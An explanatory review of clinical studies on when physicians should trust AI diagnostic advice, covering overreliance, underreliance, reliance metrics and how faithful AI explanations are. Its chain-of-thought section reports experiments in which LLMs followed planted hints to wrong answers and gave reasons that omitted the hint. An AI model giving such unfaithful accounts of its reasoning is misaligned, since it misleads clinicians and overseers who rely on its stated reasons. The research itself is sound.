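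The interface determines how much work a physician has to do to get a useful answer. AMIE provided a completed assessment and the nephrologists saw finished suggestions, whereas the physicians in the 2024 trial started with an empty chat window. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tested a purpose-built tool. Physicians using it did better than those using conventional resources, whether they saw its assessment before or after making their own. But a prepared answer doesn't always produce a clear improvement. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, an LLM's standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5 points and a differential diagnosis raised it by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

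The type of task may not explain why GPT-4 helped physicians more in the management trial than in the diagnostic one. O'Sullivan and colleagues infer from the two trials that LLMs may help more with treatment than with diagnosis, but by their own summary, diagnostic decisions in the management trial improved by 12.1% and management decisions by 6.1%. Physicians with GPT-4 spent longer on each case in the management trial but not in the diagnostic one, so some of the gain could come from thinking more carefully.

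A clinician's experience may also affect how much AI helps. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones. It also found that a clinician and AI together rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The nephrology trial found no clear difference by experience, but it was too small to rule one out.

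### The case for letting the AI answer alone

In the 100-case example, the cautious clinician and the AI together get 82.7 diagnoses right, while the AI alone gets 85. Leaving the diagnosis to the AI would therefore give 2.3 more right answers per 100 patients and save the clinician's time. The medical reference service epocrates summarizes a broader argument of this kind, that clinicians sometimes misjudge when to trust a model and that experts are especially likely to reject its advice. One of the main pieces of evidence for this argument is the 2024 trial, in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it.

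Critics reply that written cases leave out the work of gathering information, so GPT-4's 92% also depended on the clinicians who had questioned and examined the patients. In the chest-pain study by Goh and colleagues, the physicians watched a video of a patient and looked at the ECG themselves, while GPT-4 received text that already described the ECG abnormality. In the cardiology trial, AMIE had no access to the dates of two tests of a heart's pumping function, and it concluded that one result had to be wrong because the two contradicted each other. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right and differed because the patient had received treatment between the tests.

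This reply shows that someone has to question and examine the patient, but that person may not need to make the diagnosis. A physician could measure the blood pressure in both arms of the man with the torn aorta and leave the interpretation to the AI. In practice, the two jobs are hard to separate because physicians choose what to measure according to what they suspect. A physician who suspects only a heart attack may never check the second arm.

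How far the AI's lead extends beyond written cases is also uncertain. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 studies of LLMs in clinical medicine up to September 2025, of which 1,048 used data from real patients and only 19 of those were prospective randomized trials. Bentegeac and colleagues report from the same review that LLMs beat humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced. Many of the models tested are now outdated, so today's might do better.

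Counting right answers also treats all errors as equally bad. In the example, the AI alone gets none of the nine cases that only the clinician gets right, while the cautious pair gets about seven of them. If those nine include the torn aortas and the extra cases the AI gets right are mostly minor complaints, the pair is safer despite its lower score. The reverse is just as possible, and a single accuracy figure can't show which is true.

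A hospital could also divide the work between the clinician and the AI instead of having the clinician review every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the two. But studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers call for controlled experiments to test whether the division itself improves results.

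## Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

In the 100-case example, the clinician gave up some of their own right answers and rejected some of the AI's. Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. Researchers call avoiding both "appropriate reliance". Avoiding both is difficult because a clinician who already knew which advice was wrong would have little need for the AI.

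### Counting the two failures

Each failure has its own rate:

overreliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice given

underreliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice given

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with AI advice based on several kinds of data. Participants who received no explanations followed 69.9% of the right advice and overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice, so their underreliance rate was about 30% and their overreliance rate about 60%.

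A clinician's overall rate of agreement with an AI does not show how often they follow its right advice and reject its wrong advice. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and two clinicians each agree with it 80 times. The first agrees with the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones, so gets all 100 questions right. The second agrees with 60 of the right answers and all 20 wrong ones, so gets 60 right.

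Agreement also doesn't show that the advice had any effect. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the physicians anything.

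| AI's suggestion | Physician could see it | Physician could not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Matched in 29 of 51 (57%) | Matched in 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | Matched in 73 of 89 (82%) | Matched in 47 of 73 (64%) |

Physicians often made the same mistake as an AI whose answer they had never seen, presumably because the same symptoms misled both. Counting every shared mistake as overreliance would give a rate of 57%, but seeing the advice could explain at most about 17 percentage points of that, and even this difference could be due to chance. To measure reliance, researchers need either the clinician's answer from before the advice or a comparison group of clinicians who got no advice.

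In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) examined about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but its effect on decision quality varied widely between tasks.

### A single score for appropriate reliance

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) proposes one score that covers both rejecting right advice and following wrong advice. The score requires AI-second work, in which the clinician answers each case before seeing the AI's answer and again afterwards. Each of the three answers is marked right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight possible patterns. In pattern 011, for example, the clinician's first answer was wrong, the AI's was right and the clinician's final answer was right.

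| Pattern | First answer | AI | Final answer | Appropriate reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | Yes |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Only if confidence falls |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Only if confidence rises |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No (overreliance) |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | No (underreliance) |
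| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | No |

With *N* for the total number of cases and a subscript for the number that follow each pattern, the score is

appropriate reliance = (*N*₀₁₁ + *N*₁₀₁ + *N*₀₀₁ + *N*₀₀₀↓ + *N*₁₁₁↑) ÷ *N*

The arrows mark cases in which the clinician's confidence fell or rose after the advice. Cabitza and colleagues call a score of 0.6 or more excellent, a score below 0.3 poor and a score below 0.2 insufficient. Scores across their six diagnostic tasks averaged 0.28 and ranged from 0.17 for ECGs to 0.39 for spinal X-rays.

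The rule about confidence makes these scores understate how well clinicians handled the advice. In most cases the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, and such a case adds nothing to the score unless the clinician becomes more confident, which is impossible for a clinician who already chose 6 on the six-point confidence scale. In the six tasks, the AI contradicted the clinician's first answer 27% of the time. A clinician who settled all these disagreements correctly, but whose confidence never changed, would score only about 0.27, or "poor". The average of 0.28 therefore doesn't mean that clinicians mishandled 72% of the advice. The separate counts for patterns 100 and 010 are easier to interpret.

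### Evidence of overreliance

The best-known experiment on overreliance in medicine predates today's LLM-based tools. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

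| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that found a smaller effect with an LLM. In mid-2025, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using LLMs and judging their output. Each physician worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes. The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors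 as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only half of the vignettes contained errors, so the loss on those was probably closer to 28 points. The physicians' 20 hours of training did not prevent this loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the loss.

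Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, which makes overreliance look larger than it is. If physicians score 75% unaided and 85% with right advice, and ignore all wrong advice, they will score ten points lower when the advice is wrong. That whole drop comes from losing useful help. Neither experiment had a group without advice, so we can't tell how much of the difference arose this way. The loss of help is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%, but the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read.

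In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system from Lunit. The researchers chose many cases that the system got wrong. On 14 cancers that the system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with AI. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often when using the system.

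For 14 healthy women whom the system had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these women's images with three marks, which the system had given suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked her for recall without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

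The order of the readings could also explain both results, because every reader worked without AI first and with AI second. If readers had become less inclined to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms even without AI. A study in which half of the readers started with the AI could rule this out.

### Evidence of underreliance

Cabitza and colleagues drew on 314 clinicians who read knee MRIs, spinal X-rays, ECGs and three kinds of endoscopy video or image. The simulated AI was right in about 80% of cases. Its advice raised accuracy by an average of 2 points according to the paper's summary and 3.5 according to its results section. The gains ranged from 1 point for knee MRIs to 9 for spinal X-rays.

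When the AI contradicted them, clinicians kept their first answer 72% of the time. This protected them from wrong advice, since they kept roughly four to six right answers for each one they abandoned. But they also missed much of the benefit of right advice, leaving nearly two errors uncorrected for each one they corrected. The exception was spinal X-rays, where clinicians accepted right advice more often than they refused it, but only seven specialists took part and they read just 12 images. The knee MRI figures match those in the seven data sets discussed earlier, so the two analyses probably share data and don't confirm each other.

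Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Everyone read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus marks on the image. Rejecting right advice reduced accuracy more than following wrong advice did, and was associated with high uncertainty. A possible explanation is that clinicians who can't judge a scan are equally unable to judge the AI's advice about it.

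Underreliance also appears with a real AI and real experts. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find prostate cancer on MRI scans and tested it with eight practicing radiologists. In the first round, which had 75 cases, the radiologists were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% after seeing the AI's answer, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time. The gap between the assisted radiologists and the AI could be due to chance. In a second round of 100 cases, the assisted radiologists were right 69.6% of the time and the AI 76.0%, a wider gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

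### Why some studies find one failure and others the opposite

The same clinicians can both follow wrong advice and reject right advice. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating in about 80% of cases when the AI's suggestion was wrong and in about 20% of cases when it was right. The errors in the second group were all rejections of right advice, because the radiologists had been shown the correct rating. Which kind of error is more common depends on how often the AI is wrong. The table applies the two error rates to 1,000 mammograms.

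| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Errors after wrong suggestions | Errors after right suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 401 | 102 |
| 30% (as in the experiment) | 241 | 142 |
| 20% | 160 | 162 |
| 5% | 40 | 193 |

At the experiment's error rate, most of the radiologists' errors follow wrong suggestions from the AI. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, nearly five times as many errors would follow right suggestions as wrong ones, even if the radiologists behaved the same way. Overreliance is therefore likely to look like the main problem in studies that plant many errors, and underreliance in studies with a fairly accurate AI. In the trial in Pakistan, the AI was wrong in half of the vignettes for the group given flawed advice, compared with about a fifth of cases in the work by Cabitza and colleagues.

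The table assumes the two rates stay the same, but they may not. Radiologists who rarely find a mistake in an AI's suggestions may stop checking them, and would then follow a larger share of the few that are wrong. Forty missed cancers could also do more harm than 193 slightly wrong ratings.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones an AI makes by itself. In the Spanish consultations, seeing the AI's own errors raised the share of diagnoses that matched the AI's wrong one by 17 points, though this estimate is uncertain. In the nephrology trial, GPT-5's own errors almost never made physicians give up a right answer. This suggests that natural errors mislead physicians less than planted ones, but the physicians in that trial had also answered before seeing the AI's advice, which may have protected them.

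Whether clinicians answer before seeing the AI's advice probably explains part of the difference. A clinician who has just written down a diagnosis has to change it to follow AI advice that disagrees, and people tend to stick with answers they have given. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the suggested rating with the image, so they had no earlier answer to change. But this can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the head CT study did not have to answer before seeing the AI's prediction, and underreliance was still the larger problem.

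Across the six tasks, there was little sign that clinicians followed more accurate AIs more often. The simulated AI for spinal X-rays was less accurate than the average specialist, yet these specialists switched to its answer in 44% of disagreements, a higher share than in any other task. Recent experience with the AI may matter more than its long-run accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians whose trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make a mistake, even though it was performing as well as expected. By contrast, the radiologists in the mammography experiment began with ten correct AI suggestions in a row.

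Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on scans where an AI had wrongly flagged one. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. Each group provided only 30 ratings, but the pattern fits the mammography results. Experience doesn't explain why some studies find mainly underreliance, though. The participants in the head CT study had a mean age of 28.5, and many were novices, so if inexperience were the explanation, they should have followed the AI too readily.

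Some overreliance on AI advice has little to do with the fact that it comes from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A physician who is unsure about the man with the torn aorta might accept "probably a heart attack" from a senior colleague as readily as from an AI.

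### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies target overreliance, and the simplest is to have clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice. This preserves an independent opinion but can make them too attached to it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this trade-off outside medicine, with people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Delaying the AI's advice, or showing it only on request, tended to reduce overreliance but did not change overall accuracy. It also increased underreliance, because participants either rejected right advice or never saw it.

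The reverse change had a similarly small effect on the prostate radiologists. Before their second round, they received a summary of how well they and the AI had done in the first. During the second round, they saw the AI's answer immediately. They followed the AI more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Because the order and the feedback changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

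Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice makes most sense when the AI's errors are frequent or dangerous. If the AI is much more accurate than the clinician, this rule may cause more wrong answers than it prevents. A clinic could also apply the rule selectively, for instance to chest pain but not to routine drug doses.

Cognitive forcing functions make the clinician think about the evidence before accepting advice. The software might impose a short wait, or ask the physician to name one finding that doesn't fit the AI's diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in 2021 that these measures can reduce overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups them with "evaluative AI", which presents evidence about several possibilities instead of recommending one. Explanations, the other common remedy for overreliance, are supposed to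 help people judge the AI itself.

For the man with the torn aorta, a question about findings that don't fit a heart attack could direct the clinician's attention to his unequal blood pressures. But answering such questions takes time in every case, including the many in which the AI is right. A 30-second pause for each of 40 patients adds 20 minutes to a shift. Busy clinicians may start typing anything to dismiss the question, and those who do reflect may persuade themselves to reject good advice.

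RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) suggests making users feel accountable for their decisions. This could reduce careless acceptance of AI advice, but a clinician who fears blame for trusting a machine may also reject right advice. It is also unclear how much more accountable physicians can be made to feel, since they already answer for their diagnoses.

A warning that appears only when advice looks doubtful should take less time, since the clinician can move quickly through the other cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard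 medical tests, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation.

The rating was the average confidence of three LLMs in the recommendation. The plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial sets out the colors:

- Red means that average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests.
- Orange means that it is above that level but below 100%.
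- Green means that all three models are 100% confident.

Physicians given the warnings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most promising result for a remedy in this area because it comes from a randomized trial with physicians. But the combined score doesn't show whether they rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice, or how much of the improvement came from the traffic light rather than the general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

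Real errors will probably be harder to flag than those planted by researchers. The three rating models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 was rating its own recommendations. This matters little for planted errors, which GPT-5.1 could perhaps detect because they differed from its own answer. But GPT-5.1 may well rate its own mistakes as reliable, and the other two models may make the same mistakes. The physician would then see an orange or even green light next to wrong advice, which could be worse than no light.

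A red light on right advice is harmful too, because it encourages underreliance. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a warning was often justified. If an AI were wrong 5% of the time, a light that turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones would flag 40 wrong and 190 right recommendations per 1,000. Physicians who learn that most warnings are false may start to ignore them, and some clinicians in Kenya did ignore red alerts.

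### Whether reliance is the right thing to measure

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues on four grounds that researchers pay too much attention to whether clinicians follow an AI.

Physicians usually follow only part of an AI's advice. A physician may order one of the seven tests an LLM lists and ignore its diagnosis, and a count of accepted and rejected answers doesn't capture this partial reliance. The AI's role in an experiment may also be unrealistic. Advice that influences participants who have to look at it may be useless in a hospital if it arrives after the physician has ordered treatment.

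The AI's task is also usually only part of the clinician's. Wrong advice can lead to a useful action, such as another test or an earlier follow-up visit. If an LLM wrongly suggests a clot in the lungs for the man with the torn aorta, the physician may order a CT scan that reveals the tear. A study of reliance would record that she followed wrong advice, even though the advice could have saved his life. Clinicians may also use an AI in ways that don't involve accepting its answer, such as to help explain a decision to a patient or colleague.

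These objections apply most strongly to LLMs, which produce long answers that clinicians can use in part. They are weaker for a program that marks a suspected cancer on a mammogram, because the reader has to decide whether to recall the woman. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance, but they want experiments to reproduce more of the clinician's actual work and measure whether the AI helps with the clinician's goals.

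*Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* describes a related proposal by Rodman and Zwaan to judge an LLM partly by whether clinicians reason better with it than without it. That comparison can show whether a tool helps, but it gives little guidance on how to improve one that doesn't. If assisted physicians do no better than unaided ones, they may be ignoring good advice or following bad advice. A hospital needs to measure how often each happens, because a forced pause that helps with the second problem could make the first one worse.

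## Whether an explanation shows how the AI reached its answer

Many tools give reasons with their advice, and a clinician could use those reasons to decide whether to follow it. This works best if the reasons are the ones that produced the answer. They always are in some kinds of software but often aren't in others, and a clinician usually can't tell which is the case by reading them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

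A faithful explanation describes what produced the AI's answer. A plausible explanation is one a clinician finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays. The word refers to the type of X-ray machine, but hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds. If such a network gave a patient a high score for pneumonia, "The word 'portable' appears in the corner" could be a faithful explanation, but no radiologist would accept it as a reason. An explanation that cited a hazy area in the right lung would sound convincing, but it would be unfaithful if the haze had no effect on the score.

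The implausible explanation is more useful here because it exposes a flaw in the network. The plausible one may describe the patient correctly, but a radiologist who checks the X-ray and finds the haze still won't know that the network didn't use it to reach its answer.

### Rules and points

MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they listed the rules that had produced its answer. For example, one rule in a simplified teaching version of the program applies when a patient has serious burns and the bacteria in their blood are rod-shaped and Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test). The rule treats these findings as weak evidence that the bacteria are *Pseudomonas*, with a score of 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

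Switching a rule off and running the program again shows whether it mattered. Suppose a second rule supports *Pseudomonas* with a value of 0.5. MYCIN combined two positive values *x* and *y* as

*x* + *y* − *xy* = 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.7

Without the burns rule, the certainty drops to 0.5, so the rule did contribute. But the list of rules doesn't explain why burns make *Pseudomonas* more likely or show whether 0.4 is a good estimate, and MYCIN would have listed the rule even if it were mistaken.

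A risk score that adds up points is equally easy to read. Take a made-up sepsis score with a baseline of −3, which adds 1 for fever and 1.5 for high lactate, a possible sign that the body's tissues lack oxygen. For a patient with both findings:

score = −3 + 1 + 1.5 = −0.5

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^0.5) = 38%

These contributions are exact because the score contains nothing else. If the lactate result turns out to belong to another patient, the clinician can subtract 1.5 from the score and get the correct risk of 12%.

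The contributions add up in points but not in percentages. Fever raises the risk from 5% to 12% if lactate is normal, but from 18% to 38% if lactate is high, so there is no single answer to how much of the 38% is due to fever.

Contributions also show what raised or lowered the score, not what caused the disease. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. For example, a sepsis score may go up when a physician orders antibiotics, even though the antibiotics did not cause the sepsis.

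### Shapley values for complex models

A neural network has no list of points to read. SHAP, a widely used method, instead estimates each finding's contribution using Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose a complex model gives these estimates for the same two findings:

| Findings present | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
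| Neither | 5% |
| Fever only | 10% |
| High lactate only | 15% |
| Both | 40% |

If fever comes first, it adds 5 percentage points and lactate then adds 30. If lactate comes first, it adds 10 points and fever then adds 25. A Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

fever = (5 + 25) ÷ 2 = 15 points

lactate = (30 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20 points

Together, the two Shapley values account for the 35 points between 5% and 40%. Suppose the lactate result was wrong and the true value is normal. A clinician who subtracts lactate's 20 points gets a risk of 20%, but the model's estimate for fever alone is 10%. Both Shapley values are correct, but they don't show that the two findings matter mainly in combination.

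For most complex models, the values are also approximations. Thirty findings can be present or absent in more than a billion combinations, so the software usually tries only a sample. Most models also need a value for every input, so the software can't simply leave out a finding such as lactate. It commonly fills in values from other patients, but this can produce combinations that no real patient has, and the model's answers to those may be meaningless. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) note in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that people can deliberately fool SHAP, and that the recommended defense is to keep such unrealistic cases out of the calculation.

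### Heat maps

A heat map colors the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's score. The simplest method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the network's last layer of filters to find the patterns that the score depends on most, then colors the areas where they appear.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left, and redrew the map each time. A faithful map should change completely. Grad-CAM and the simplest method passed, but maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines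 in any picture without having learned what the picture shows. A map that merely outlines the lungs in a chest X-ray can therefore look like a sensible explanation even if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

Passing this test once is not enough. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated it with eight methods on chest X-rays. Five failed on pneumothorax images and two on pneumonia images, but Guided BackProp passed on both. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task and the images, which may explain the contradiction.

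Other studies compare heat maps with areas that radiologists have marked. Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven heat-map methods this way on ten conditions in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Grad-CAM came closest to the radiologists' markings, but its overlap with them was on average 24% worse than that of a second group of radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*. The gap was largest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes.

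Arun and colleagues also averaged the areas marked as pneumonia on other patients' X-rays and used the result as the "explanation" for every new patient. This fixed map matched the radiologists' markings better than seven of the eight methods did, although it contained no information about the new patient or the network. The eighth method, XRAI, beat the fixed map but failed the test with random weights on both sets of images.

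Overlap with a radiologist's markings therefore measures whether a heat map is plausible, but is weak evidence of whether it is faithful. If a network relies on the word "portable" in the corner of an image, a faithful map would highlight that corner and score zero for overlap. A hospital that wants to locate an abnormality can use a network trained to mark it instead of a heat map, as Arun and colleagues recommend.

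Covering parts of the image is a more direct test of faithfulness. If a highlighted area influenced the score, hiding it should change the score more than hiding other areas. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied this test to medical LLMs that accept images, covering 256 patches of each X-ray one at a time. It also used two measures of how well the heat maps overlapped with marked abnormalities. Every LLM failed at least one of the three tests, while networks trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three. So the failures of newer, more general systems don't mean that every heat map is wrong.

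Even this test can mislead. A gray square in the middle of a lung is unlike anything in the network's training images, so the score may change because of the square rather than what it hides. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes ways to reduce this problem, such as making some networks skip the patch instead of painting over it, but notes that researchers in medical imaging don't yet commonly do so.

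Even a faithful heat map doesn't show how the network used the highlighted area. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two nearly identical maps, one for why it might be a Siberian husky and one for why it might be a flute. Similarly, a map that highlights the aorta of the man with chest pain could accompany a high or a low score for dissection.

### Reasons written by an LLM

LLMs can write out their reasoning before they answer (chain-of-thought reasoning) or justify an answer afterwards. Reasoning that comes first can influence the answer. But the model generates its reasons like any other text, and they are not guaranteed to match the calculation that produced the answer.

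Researchers can't read that calculation directly in a commercial model, but they can change the question and see whether the answer changes. In one test, they add a cue with no medical content, such as a hint that a particular answer is correct. If the model then switches to that answer, the cue caused the change, and a faithful explanation should include the cue.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran this test on three LLMs with 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In the first experiment, the models answered 86–92% of the questions correctly without hints. The researchers then added a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

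| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Two of the models usually justified the wrong option without mentioning the hint that had led them to it. The researchers used a simple text-matching program to find mentions of the hint, so they may have missed some subtle ones, but probably too few to change this result. Mentioning the hint didn't make a model less likely to follow it, since Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the others did.

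The test is better evidence that a model's stated reasons can be unfaithful than that the model is gullible. A model may reasonably assume that a line stating the correct answer came from someone who knows it. Real patient records contain no such lines, but they do contain suspected diagnoses, which can steer an LLM in the same way. For example, an LLM may adopt a physician's suspicion of a heart attack but list only the chest pain and risk factors as its reasons.

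Afolabi and colleagues also gave the models three example questions in which the right answer was always B. This cue barely affected the models' answers to the next question, although similar patterns had misled older LLMs.

In another experiment, the models had to quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues deleted these parts one at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, which they take as a sign that many of the stated reasons had not mattered. This is weaker evidence than the hint test, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If a patient's pain has moved to his back and the blood pressure differs between his arms, a model may use both clues and still diagnose dissection when one is deleted.

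*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared how much a detail changed a model's answers with how often the model's explanations mentioned that detail. In one exam question, the patient's mental state on arrival had one of the largest effects on a model's answer, but only about 10% of the model's explanations mentioned it. The study used only 30 questions and older models, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. But the example shows that explanations can omit influential medical findings, not just planted hints.

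*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to hint tests on the grounds that an explanation that leaves out a hint might be incomplete rather than false. The study had small LLMs write their reasoning many times and counted how often at least one version mentioned the hint. When the hint came from a professor, one model's rate approached 90% with 16 versions, while the other models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a pattern of black squares or hidden data, extra versions made little difference.

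This suggests that some models do express the influence of a hint, but only sometimes. That doesn't help a clinician much, because they normally see one version and can't know what it leaves out. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that users often don't see even that, because many products hide the reasoning or show a summary written by a smaller model. They conclude that developers should stop offering such reasoning to users as an explanation, although it can still make answers more accurate. A clinician can still check the text's claims against the patient, whether or not the reasoning is faithful.

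### Cited sources

In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of staff, patients and students at Geneva University Hospitals what would make AI transparent. One of the features the panel named most often was where the information came from.

A clinician can use a citation to check whether the paper exists, supports the claim and applies to the patient, but the citation doesn't show how the AI reached its answer. PULSE, the system for hormone disorders, generates its ten candidate diagnoses before it searches for papers, so the papers can't be the reason a disease made the list, though they may affect its final rank. A researcher could test whether a paper affected the ranking by removing it and running the last step again. So even if a clinician can review the basis for an answer, as the law sometimes requires, that basis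 may not faithfully explain how the AI reached it.

Sources also help only if someone opens them. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check its sources. Clinicians with a patient in front of them may be more careful than people searching the web, but they have little time.

### Whether medicine should use only readable models

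Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or point scores. If a simple explanation matched everything a complex model computes, it could replace the model, so an explanation of a model that is still needed must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, the clinician doesn't know whether a given patient is among the 10% for whom it is wrong.

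This argument works well against a simple imitation of a whole model, but less well against a narrow statement about one patient. "With normal lactate, the model's estimate would have been 10%" can be exactly true, even though it leaves out almost everything else about the model. Rudin replies that such statements don't help a clinician who knows something the model doesn't. With a point score, the clinician can see that the score ignores a finding and adjust for it.

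Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate for data made up of meaningful facts, such as age, diagnoses and test results. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, different methods varied in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions more than changing the method did. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable model for predicting strokes that was as accurate as the best complex ones.

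If hospitals had been able to read Epic's sepsis score as a list of points, they could have seen from the start how much an antibiotic order raised it.

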